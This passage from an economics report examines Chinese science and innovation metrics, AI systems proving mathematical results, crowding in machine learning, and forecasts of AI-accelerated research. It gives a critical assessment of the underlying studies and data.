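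The correction also assumes that the additional home citations are undeserved. Some evidence supports this, since in countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to come from articles on a related topic. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Chinese researchers may cite colleagues or senior figures who could later judge their proposals and promotions, but they did not test this. Home bias can also arise without favouritism. If foreign scientists overlook good Chinese papers, a larger share of the citations to Chinese papers comes from China, even if Chinese researchers cite exactly the papers they should.

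### Chinese chemistry in American papers

In the earlier study, Qiu and colleagues examined whether foreign scientists overlook good Chinese work. They looked at citations from the United States in chemistry, a field in which China is strong. Their sample was 751 of the world's most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China.

It is difficult to compare papers of the same quality. Qiu and colleagues matched articles from Chinese laboratories with articles from other countries published in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and lead scientists at similar career stages. The matched articles also had similar numbers of citations from outside the United States, after the correction for home bias. This left 6,905 Chinese articles and 9,287 others. For each article, they listed later American articles on closely related topics and checked which ones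 cited it.

On average, a related American article had a 3.2 percent chance of citing a matched article. The chance was 28 percent lower if the matched article came from China. No other leading chemistry nation had such a disadvantage, and German and Swiss articles were cited more than comparable ones.

Lower quality is still a possible explanation, since matching cannot capture everything that makes a paper useful. But several results point to American chemists simply not knowing the work:

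- Chemists with Chinese names who worked outside China had no disadvantage, which counts against ethnic prejudice.
- The gap was about half as large for chemists in China who had trained in the United States.
- American articles with an author who had a Chinese name showed no clear gap.

Distrust of Chinese institutions could also explain some of these results. Qiu and colleagues could not rule it out, but they found that the gap was hardly larger in subfields with retracted papers, where distrust is likely to be greatest. Matching articles by citations from other countries may understate the gap. If European and Japanese chemists also overlook Chinese work, a Chinese article with as many citations as a German one is probably better.

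These results are about elite chemists, and the average Chinese paper may well be weaker. Among all chemistry articles, those from China received 48 percent fewer American citations than those from other foreign countries. Adjusting for the year and the journal reduces the gap to 24 percent. About half of the gap therefore reflects how recent the Chinese articles are and which journals published them, though a less prestigious journal is often a sign of less important work.

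American inventors also make less use of Chinese chemistry. In the matched comparisons, their patents cited Chinese articles 30 to 42 percent less often than the matched articles. Research adds less to world progress when people in other countries don't use it. Soviet science was also used less abroad, because of censorship and the language barrier, but these Chinese articles were in English-language journals that any American chemist could read.

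The two studies imply that raw citation counts overstate China's contribution because Chinese researchers cite one another so much. They also imply that the corrected counts understate it, because those counts depend more on citations from foreign researchers, who miss some Chinese work.

### Strong and weak fields

By 2021, China published more articles in leading journals than any other country in 7 of the 20 fields. Its researchers wrote 45 percent of the articles in materials science and over 40 percent in computer science, agricultural science and engineering. The chemistry study also counted highly cited researchers, those with several papers among the most cited 1 percent in their field.

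| Field | China's share of papers, 2000–2015 | China's share of highly cited researchers, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Materials science | 20.0% | 26.1% |
| Chemistry | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Engineering | 14.8% | 18.9% |
| Physics | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Computer science | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Molecular biology and genetics | 10.0% | 1.4% |
| Clinical medicine | 5.3% | 0.1% |

China had more than its share of highly cited researchers in materials science, chemistry and engineering, and almost none in medicine. Home bias probably raises all of these figures, but it cannot explain the large differences between fields.

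China's best fields are largely experimental, whereas Soviet science was strongest in theory. The most likely reason is money, since Chinese laboratories could buy equipment on the world market and their budgets grew much faster than their staff. Materials science and chemistry may also suit a large workforce particularly well, because many groups can make and test different compounds at the same time.

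Ates and Jeon link China's trouble developing mRNA vaccines during the pandemic to its low spending on basic research. The United States still had a clear lead in biotechnology patents in 2020.

ITIF, a Washington think tank, studied ten advanced industries over 20 months. Its report, *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024), found Chinese firms at the leading edge in two and not far behind in four others. ITIF expected Chinese firms to equal or overtake Western leaders within about a decade.

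### Who does the research in Chinese industry

Companies do more than three-quarters of Chinese R&D, so its economic effect depends mainly on them. König, Song and colleagues (2020), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, studied Chinese manufacturers between 2007 and 2012 with a model in which firms can improve by imitating or innovating. A firm that imitates meets another firm at random and may copy its technology if the other firm is more productive. A firm that innovates pays for research and may discover something new.

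Firms far behind the leaders gain most from imitation because they can learn from nearly every firm they meet. The most productive firms have few others to learn from, so they should do most of the research. In the data, productivity grew about 3.6 percentage points a year faster at firms that reported R&D than at equally productive firms that did not.

In the basic version of the model, TFP in manufacturing grows by 3.6 percent a year, compared with 3 percent in the data. Imitation accounts for 80 percent of the growth and innovation for 20 percent. This split holds only in the short run, because without innovation firms would eventually have nothing better to copy and growth would stop.

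China's R&D was often done by the wrong firms. The share of firms doing R&D rose much less steeply with productivity than in Taiwan, where it went from 10 percent at the 60th percentile of productivity to over 35 percent at the 99th. State support and easier credit made research attractive to some large but not very productive Chinese firms, while better firms could not afford it. Lehr found that American firms have misallocated research too, but König and colleagues estimate that R&D in mainland China was also less productive than in Taiwan for reasons other than misallocation.

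Some of the R&D that Chinese firms reported may not have been real. China gives tax breaks to firms that spend enough on R&D, and an earlier study that König and colleagues cite found that many firms qualified by relabelling ordinary expenses. In one version of their model, about 10 percent of all manufacturers can do this. Since only about 15 percent reported any R&D, two-thirds of the apparent research firms would not be genuine. The genuine ones would then perform much better than the whole reporting group does. Among the most productive firms, their TFP would grow almost 12 percentage points a year faster than that of firms without research.

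A version without any faking fits the data about equally well, so the two-thirds figure is only a possibility. But even much less relabelling would make official statistics overstate Chinese research. Dividing progress by reported spending would then make Chinese researchers look less productive than they are.

Other studies cited by König and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in a Chinese firm's R&D was associated with about 3 percent more patents, compared with 6 to 10 percent in American and European firms. Relabelling or badly chosen projects could produce such a gap.

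In the model, a moderate general subsidy speeds up growth, but a very large one slows it because too many firms give up imitation for research they are not good at. König, Song and colleagues (2022) conclude in a later summary, *Innovation versus imitation*, that more R&D spending is neither necessary nor sufficient for high growth, and that getting the more productive firms to do research matters just as much. They add that their data end in 2012, before Chinese productivity growth showed signs of slowing.

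### More patents, less productivity growth?

Ates and Jeon, two economists at the Federal Reserve, found that by the late 2010s China was granting its residents more patents per person than the United States was. Patents that inventors also register in a major foreign office are a better sign of quality, and China still had far fewer of these per person than the United States or South Korea. But because China has so many people, its share of the world total of these patents nearly matched that of the United States by 2020. China's share of the most-cited tenth of patents granted in the United States rose from almost nothing in 2010 to about 4 percent in 2022.

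They also compared China in the late 2010s with South Korea in the mid-1980s, when South Korea was about as poor relative to the United States. China had about ten times as many patents per person, and about four times as many internationally registered ones. Few countries have become rich as quickly as South Korea, so Ates and Jeon see considerable potential for China to grow through innovation. They caution that the policies behind the boom have also distorted the economy.

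The Federal Reserve's *An Assessment of China's Innovative Capacity, Accessible Data* describes an index of total factor productivity (TFP) that climbed steeply in the 2000s to about 1.05, then fell to about 0.95 by the end of the 2010s. If this is right, China became less efficient during the same decade in which it caught up in patents and scientific papers.

The index came from an older edition of the Penn World Table, a database that economists use to compare countries. The decline has since disappeared because the editors replaced one measure of Chinese GDP with another, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy*. In the tenth edition, Chinese TFP shrank between 2009 and 2019, and its growth ranked 83rd among 118 countries. In the eleventh, from October 2025, it grew by 2.3 percent a year over the same period and ranked sixth.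 The estimates of labour and capital hardly changed between the two editions.

Earlier editions used GDP estimates by the economist Harry Wu, who distrusted the official figures. Wu measured industrial growth from the physical output of over a hundred goods, such as tonnes of coal and metres of cloth. For education, health care, finance and government, Wu assumed no growth in output per worker, while official figures implied 5 to 6 percent a year.

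The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025) notes that the switch to official GDP makes the table consistent with other standard databases. Robert Inklaar, one of the table's editors, told The Economist that it seemed unfair to single out China when other emerging economies also have doubtful statistics. He also thought Wu's method had become less suitable over time. Tonnes and metres do not capture quality improvements, which matter more as products become more sophisticated, and services now make up more of the economy.

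These are good reasons to doubt Wu's estimates, but they are not evidence that the official ones are right. Local officials have reasons to exaggerate growth, and *A shift-share analysis of productivity growth* (Xia, 2026) mentions independent estimates that the economy shrank in 2022, when official figures showed growth. The revision therefore removes the main evidence that Chinese TFP fell, but it does not establish how fast TFP rose.

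TFP growth slowed even in the new table. FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for China*, which reproduces the new series, shows growth of 4.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, 2.5 percent from 2010 to 2019 and 1.7 percent from 2019 to 2023. Brandt et al. (2024) estimate that it fell from 3.1 percent a year in the 2000s to 1.1 percent in the 2010s. Chinese research grew rapidly while productivity growth roughly halved, much as American research grew without raising productivity growth.

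### The case that China is getting better at innovation

Some recent reports give a more optimistic account. The official report of June 2026 cites progress in home-grown chips and operating systems and regular flights by a Chinese-built airliner. Contracts for buying or licensing technology and related services rose in value from 2.8 trillion yuan in 2020 to 7.6 trillion in 2025, which the report cites as evidence that research is reaching the market more efficiently. USCC's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), a chapter from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, concludes that planning, state money and a willingness to adjust have let China overcome earlier failures of industrial policy.

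Contracts and new products show that Chinese firms use more new technology, but they do not show how much that technology cost to develop. A state that spends enough can produce an airliner or a chip even if its research is inefficient, as the Soviet Union did with rockets.

Xia's July 2026 study offers more direct evidence. Using China's economic censuses, Xia finds that output per worker grew 44.5 percent from 2013 to 2018 and 43.8 percent from 2018 to 2023, so productivity growth hardly slowed. Nearly all of the gains came from industries becoming more productive rather than from workers moving to more productive industries, and Xia credits part of this to rising R&D.

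The second figure looks too high. Official GDP grew only about 5 percent a year between 2018 and 2023, and employment fell slightly, so output per worker should have risen by roughly 30 percent after inflation. Output per worker also rises when firms buy more machines, even if technology does not improve.

The results for individual industries are less encouraging than the total. Manufacturing contributed 17.4 percentage points to productivity growth in the first period and 8.5 in the second, and growth slowed in 21 of its 31 branches. Yet larger manufacturers did about 60 percent of all Chinese R&D in 2024. The industries that sped up while gaining workers were all in services, where output is harder to measure. About a fifth of the second period's gains within industries came from education, health care, finance and government, for which Wu assumed no growth.

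China is getting better at making advanced products. Xia names electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels as globally competitive industries. But a few industries can excel while most others improve slowly, and none of these reports shows that a given amount of Chinese research achieves more now than it did ten years ago.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

TFP growth in China combines two kinds of progress. If a Chinese firm learns to build a turbine that German firms already make, China becomes more productive, but the world's best technology does not improve. Economists call this catching up. If the firm designs a better turbine than anyone else's, it advances the world frontier, and firms elsewhere can learn from it.

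Copying a complicated product takes research, because engineers have to understand it and adapt it to local materials and suppliers. Official statistics rightly count much of this work as experimental development. Copying is still easier than inventing a new product, because someone has already shown that the product is possible, but catching up gets harder as the gap with richer countries closes. China's income per person rose from about 5 percent of the American level in 2004 to about 20 percent in 2024. Part of the slowdown in TFP growth may therefore have occurred because China had already done much of the easy copying. That part would have occurred even if its researchers had become steadily better.

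König and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which Chinese firms learn from abroad. In that version, better allocation of research raises growth temporarily and leaves China permanently richer relative to the leading countries. But it doesn't change China's long-run growth rate, which is limited to the rate at which those countries grow.

For this reason, China's own TFP does not measure what its researchers added to world knowledge. Productivity growth in the leading economies is a better measure. It slowed after 2000, while millions of Chinese researchers were joining the world's scientific workforce. The additional researchers may have achieved little, but under the idea production function there are several other reasons not to expect a jump in growth.

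Even a large addition has a modest effect if it arrives gradually. Suppose Chinese research raises the world total by half over 25 years and all of it is at the frontier. With the same illustrative values as before (λ = 1, β = 3 and initial growth of 1 percent a year), world technology would be growing by about 1.3 percent a year at the end of the period. The level of technology would be only about 4 percent higher than without the Chinese research. If only half the Chinese research were at the frontier, growth would reach a little under 1.2 percent. Differences this small are hard to detect in national statistics.

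If research workforces in other countries grow more slowly than before, the additional researchers in China may only offset that slowdown. World growth would then not rise, even though it would be lower without the Chinese researchers.

New knowledge also takes years to have an effect, as it did with NIH grants, and China published relatively little in leading journals until the 2010s. The citation gap suggests that Chinese results reach American laboratories and companies later than other results do, or not at all.

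Finally, some of the benefits would barely show up in other countries' TFP. When Chinese firms find a cheaper way to make solar panels, foreign power companies gain mainly by paying less for equipment. Statisticians record this largely as a lower import price rather than as productivity growth.

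## AI as added research labour: mathematics and machine learning

AI systems are the newest addition to the research workforce. In 2026 they proved conjectures that had been open for decades and carried out machine-learning research with little human help. The record covers few fields and little more than a year, but it provides early evidence of what happens when research labour suddenly becomes plentiful. Even before AI systems contributed, researchers in some of these fields were publishing more than their colleagues could read.

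### Attention in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects to see how a new paper's chances of becoming highly cited depend on how many papers its field publishes that year. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. With 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74, so the ranking changes less from year to year.

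New papers in large fields also seldom displace older ones. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. The first three columns below give Chu and Evans's estimates, and the last is the product of the first and third.

| Papers in the field per year | Disruptive | Highly disruptive (top 5% of all papers) | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
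| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

Chu and Evans conclude from the falling shares that growth may slow progress in large fields. But the number of highly disruptive papers still rises about sevenfold when a field grows a hundredfold. If the number of papers measured the number of researchers, and the number of highly disruptive papers measured progress, the parallel-effort exponent λ would be about 0.4, and doubling the number of researchers in a field would speed up its progress by about a third. Either assumption could be wrong, but the figures fit strongly diminishing returns better than stagnation.

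Chu and Evans suggest two causes. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, which discourages authors from writing about anything too unfamiliar. New ideas also compete, so if too many arrive at once, none has time to spread. In 1980, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 percent of a small field typically took nine years to get there. In the largest fields, the few papers that reached that rank did so in less than a year, so hardly any became famous by slowly gaining readers.

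Fields get older as they grow, and age could produce the same pattern. Chu and Evans found that size still mattered after they adjusted for time, and that even veteran researchers cited famous papers more often as their field grew. But they could not rule out other causes. A paper's disruption score also falls when it cites more works, because later papers are then more likely to cite one of the same works.

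### Machine learning after 2017

Machine learning is an extreme case of a crowded field. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words in each abstract as keywords and measured how unevenly each year's papers were spread over them. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate.

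The coefficient hardly changed until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years, while AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40 to over 55 percent. Computer science had also grown before 2017 without narrowing on this measure, so growth alone does not explain the change.

Lu and colleagues also followed researchers who switched between AI, computer systems and theory, and found that 53.8 percent of the switches led into AI. The other 46.2 percent include everyone who left AI, so the net gain may have been modest. Researchers also counted as switching whenever the subject of most of their papers changed from one active year to the next. The growth of AI's share of papers is better evidence of convergence.

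Reviewers' average confidence in their own reviews also fell, from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 5. Lu and colleagues suggest that many reviewers are new to the field or receive papers outside their expertise. Part of the fall may also reflect a changing mix of conferences, since the early reviews come almost entirely from one conference and the later ones from dozens.

The study's most ambitious claim is that a breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one could come. To test it, Lu and colleagues treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea is "born" when it first appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and it "dies" after three years without meeting that standard. They fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the number of living ideas in each of three periods, with the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012 and the Transformer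 in 2017 marking the boundaries. The top of each curve is the number of ideas the field could apparently sustain in that period.

Each breakthrough raised this ceiling, but the number of living ideas later fell below it. The drop was small after AlexNet and steep after the Transformer. Since large language models appeared, the number already seems to have started declining, though Lu and colleagues consider that period too short for a firm conclusion.

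The test is weak even for the earlier periods. The curve has six adjustable parameters, and there are only about six yearly observations for 2012 to 2017, so it could fit almost any path. Nouns are also a crude measure of ideas, since researchers can drop a word and keep the idea. And machine learning advanced very quickly while its researchers' attention narrowed. Lu and colleagues accept that convergence can be efficient for a while. They worry that nobody will have kept working on alternatives when the current approach stops improving, and it is not yet possible to tell from the data whether that will happen.

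Researchers who crowd into one approach duplicate more of one another's work, which lowers λ in the idea production function. If Lu and colleagues are right, crowding also makes later discoveries harder. The difficulty exponent β does not capture this, because it relates difficulty only to how far technology has advanced, not to how many alternatives researchers abandoned.

### The unit distance conjecture

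Mathematics is well suited to AI research labour because it needs no laboratory, which is one reason Soviet researchers did so well in it, and because others can check a proof without repeating an experiment.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid until one unit matched a distance that occurs in many directions. On a grid with spacing 1, for example, two points can be 5 apart along a row, along a column or diagonally, because 3² + 4² = 5². The best choice of distance gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

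In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by proving that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n, n points can be arranged in the plane with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had been testing the model, a general-purpose one with no special training for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems (OpenAI, 2026). *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation.

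The proof generalises Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems, whose elements form a lattice in a space of many dimensions. Some elements have size exactly 1 in every complex coordinate, so two lattice points that differ by one of them are one unit apart when projected onto a single coordinate, which is a plane. In a suitable series of ever larger number systems, there are enough of these elements to give each point about n^δ neighbours at distance 1. Number theorists already knew how to construct such a series.

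Nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom and Timothy Gowers, checked the proof and wrote a shorter version. The original proof gave no value for δ. The shorter version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, raised the value to 0.014. Quanta Magazine reports that people substantially improved the model's result within weeks.

Bloom says nobody had found the construction before because a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory well. Few people met all four conditions. Hiring more mathematicians with the same beliefs would have helped little, because most of them would have tried to prove the conjecture. An AI system can spend time on unlikely ideas because it costs little to run and has no career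 to protect. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can explore difficult territory for longer "without getting overwhelmed".

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to find it. "Look for a counterexample" is a very short hint, though a valuable one here. An expert who lacks a hint of k bits can try all 2^k possibilities instead. By this measure, doubling the labour makes up for only one more missing bit, so even an enormous supply of AI labour would find only somewhat harder proofs. Better judgment about which ideas to try would help much more.

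Gowers guesses that this disproof needed only short hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture needed longer ones because it used several surprising ideas. Even so, Gowers would have recommended the disproof paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation, and he expects AI to keep improving. Bloom gives a "moderated yes" on whether the result improved understanding of geometry. It revealed an unexpected link to number theory, but a proof of the conjecture would probably have required new geometric tools that mathematicians could use elsewhere.

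Another AI system later produced a 22-page draft whose construction has the same central design as OpenAI's proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes the system as a team of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The agents worked on the problem for 15 rounds, carrying partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. However, the developers already knew that the conjecture was false, and if their instructions reflected this, the agents started with the most valuable hint.

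If different models tend to have the same ideas, adding more of them will duplicate a lot of work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. A λ estimated from human researchers, who differ more in training and taste, could therefore be too high for AI.

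### The Fourier transform and quantum speedups

*More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a lecture on AI and mathematics that its author, a theoretical computer scientist, has to update with new theorems before each delivery. One of the year's results concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is among the most widely used calculations in computing. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n data points. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm in October 2026 that takes very slightly fewer steps.

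Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, worked on one such algorithm, which takes on the order of n × (log n)^(1 − 0.00302) steps. They increased the 0.00302 by about six billionths. For a million data points, even the full 0.00302 implies a saving of less than 1 percent. The result is of theoretical interest, because the formula leaves out constant factors that would almost certainly outweigh this saving on a real computer.

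That refinement mattered even less after 24 November, when, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), OpenAI proved that the number of operations needed in the standard model of such calculations is about n times the square root of log n. When AI can settle a whole question within weeks, people working on small improvements risk having their results overtaken almost at once.

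Yao and Liu's theorem and OpenAI's November result both have proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but people must still check that the formal statement means what they intended. Yao and Liu therefore compared their statement with a reference version of the problem.

In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about data that a computer must look up piece by piece. For most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer such questions with exponentially fewer look-ups than an ordinary computer. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), in The Quantum Insider, reports that the company's system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of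 a run. Aaronson writes in a November post that the proof has a Lean certificate and that experts have read and understood it.

These are real discoveries, and three days is very little time for a problem that people had worked on for years. But the discoveries are less informative about research productivity, because companies announce their successes and rarely say how many problems their systems failed to solve or what the attempts cost. OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result, for example, does not include the model's success rate on the rest of the collection.

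### Checking proofs and choosing papers

Lean can replace much of the work of checking a proof, but not the work of deciding which proofs deserve attention. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, up from about 800 for each of the previous two. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

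Submissions doubled despite new rules meant to discourage weak papers. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Some of the extra papers may contain good results that would otherwise have taken years, but others may have been submitted because doing so now takes so little effort, so the increase does not mean that theorists are discovering twice as much. If the conference accepts about as many papers as before, each author's chances will roughly halve, much as applicants' chances fell at the National Institutes of Health after 2003.

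Mathematicians are looking for other ways to judge research. Harvard CMSA's *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) describes a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, with one working group on how to evaluate and publish research and another on machine-checked proofs. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports that a group of theory professors has asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test how well the candidate understands them.

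Several machine-learning conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted ten times as many papers as the rest. The five did much of the reviewing, and accepted papers moved towards their tastes. But the simulated reviewers gave far more weight to whether a paper matched their own interests than to its quality, and the shift largely follows from that assumption.

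Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023. Checking whether an experiment happened as described takes much longer than detecting a fabricated reference, so plentiful AI labour could strain review in laboratory sciences even more than in mathematics.

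### AI agents as machine-learning researchers

Machine learning falls between mathematics and the laboratory sciences. Its experiments need computing power, but an AI system can run them without handling equipment, and many produce a numerical score.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to work as researchers at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery of the user. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

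This is strong evidence that AI can do useful research when success is easy to measure. It does not show that the agents had better ideas on average, because a system that can try many methods and keep the one with the best score needs little judgment about which will work. The comparison also favoured the agents if the 28 researchers had no similar chance to revise their ideas after each test. A method that works on small models may still fail on large ones.

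Much of research is choosing a question before anyone can score the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgment by having a model pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with expert labels 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

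With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent in most runs, so the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The rerun suggests that this kind of judgment has not improved along with the ability to prove theorems, but it does not prove that newer models have become worse. The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether the chosen project would have succeeded. Expert rankings of medical grant proposals near the funding cutoff predicted little about the projects' success, so a model could disagree with experts and still choose well.

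If AI is poor at judging which questions matter, people will have to choose them, and their time will become a bottleneck as AI agents multiply. Laboratories can reduce this problem by making more questions measurable, but they would then tend to study what is easy to score, which could narrow machine learning further.

### Scientists who use AI

In most sciences, AI is still mainly a tool for human researchers. The largest study of its effects is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Nature, 2026). They used a language model to find papers that mention AI methods among 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The papers date from 1980 to 2025, so most of the AI in the study is older than today's language models.

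Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. AI may not account for the whole difference, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt a new method. Someone who writes many papers also has more chances to write one that mentions AI.

Hao and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users had only 9.6 percent more papers and 24 percent more citations per year. Most of the threefold difference therefore seems to come from differences between the scientists who adopt AI and those who don't. Even 9.6 percent may be too high, because the comparison group contains only people who went years without writing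 an AI paper, and scientists who published little were more likely to go that long without one.

AI papers also had smaller teams, averaging 5.6 authors instead of 6.9. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, with about a third fewer on AI teams. AI may be doing work that students and postdocs used to do, or scientists may use AI more often in projects that never needed large teams.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers extended 4.63 percent less far from their centre than samples of other papers. This is a difference between two groups of papers, not a change over time, though people often describe it as a fall in the number of topics that scientists study. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so their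 narrower range could have had little direct effect on science as a whole.

The narrowing probably happens because AI needs data. AI was more common in topics whose papers often mentioned data, and this link grew stronger from early machine learning to large language models. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same conventional one. Hao and colleagues think this shows that researchers gather around popular results without building on each other's work. It could also happen because scientists in unrelated fields use the same AI method. Consistent with this, the papers that cite an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those that cite a conventional one.

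Language models seem to have raised the number of papers more than the earlier methods did. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who adopted language models produced 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. The largest gains were in the social sciences and humanities and among people whose first language is not English. The study also found that many new manuscripts had more complex language and weaker content. Castellacci and colleagues report no comparable gain in the novelty of research.

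## How the historical record is used to model AI-driven research

In most sciences, AI has so far raised the number of papers more clearly than the rate of discovery. Forecasts of a much larger effect rely on equations that economists built to explain human research. These forecasts depend on how far beyond past experience those equations hold.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse start from Bloom and colleagues' finding that research effort rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. (They call the rise worldwide, but the figures are American.) Like Bloom and colleagues, they set the parallel-effort exponent λ at 0.75, which means a difficulty exponent β of 2.4 fits the record. With these values, when research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves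 by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year.

To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology would have to improve by 12.5 percent a year. Research effort would first have to jump 21.5-fold to make progress ten times faster, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It would then have to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Ten years of such growth would multiply effort by another 29, for a total of about 620-fold. If effort instead grew smoothly from its present level, the same equation would require a rise of about 2,700-fold, or slightly more than a doubling every year.

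MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research effort could grow much faster than that. They estimate that AI models of a given ability become about ten times more efficient to run each year, and that the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. The number of AI researchers could therefore grow 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI matches the combined work of all human researchers. Total effort would still rise ten-million-fold over the following decade, enough for about 300 years of progress.

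Because the margin is so large, the exact values of λ and β hardly matter, and the form of the equation matters far more. The historical 20-fold rise was between four and five doublings in ninety years, while a ten-million-fold rise is 23 doublings in ten years. The equation assumes that the twenty-third doubling speeds up research by the same proportion as the first, and no past expansion comes close to testing this.

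MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of research effort. For a small increase in effort, it gives the same result as the original equation. For a ten-million-fold increase, technology improves about 13 times as fast, compared with 178,000 times as fast initially under the original. The alternative also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would slow progress further. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a century of progress in a decade no longer clearly follows from this equation, but they still consider it more likely than not.

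### Copies of one researcher

MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that λ is closer to 1 for AI than for people, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. They take Ekerdt and Wu's results to mean that about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers is due to a fall in average ability. With a λ of 1 and the matching β of 3.1, a century of progress in a decade would require about 290 times the effort, instead of 620 times.

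Ekerdt and Wu, however, used their correction to lower β rather than raise λ, and long records are consistent with either change. The choice matters when the number of researchers surges, because a higher λ makes the added researchers more effective immediately, while a lower β makes their effect last longer.

Copies may also be equally able but share the same blind spots. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines that every copy of the AI model Claude Fable 5 is as smart as Einstein. Their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Correlated biases would lower λ, while equal ability would raise it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

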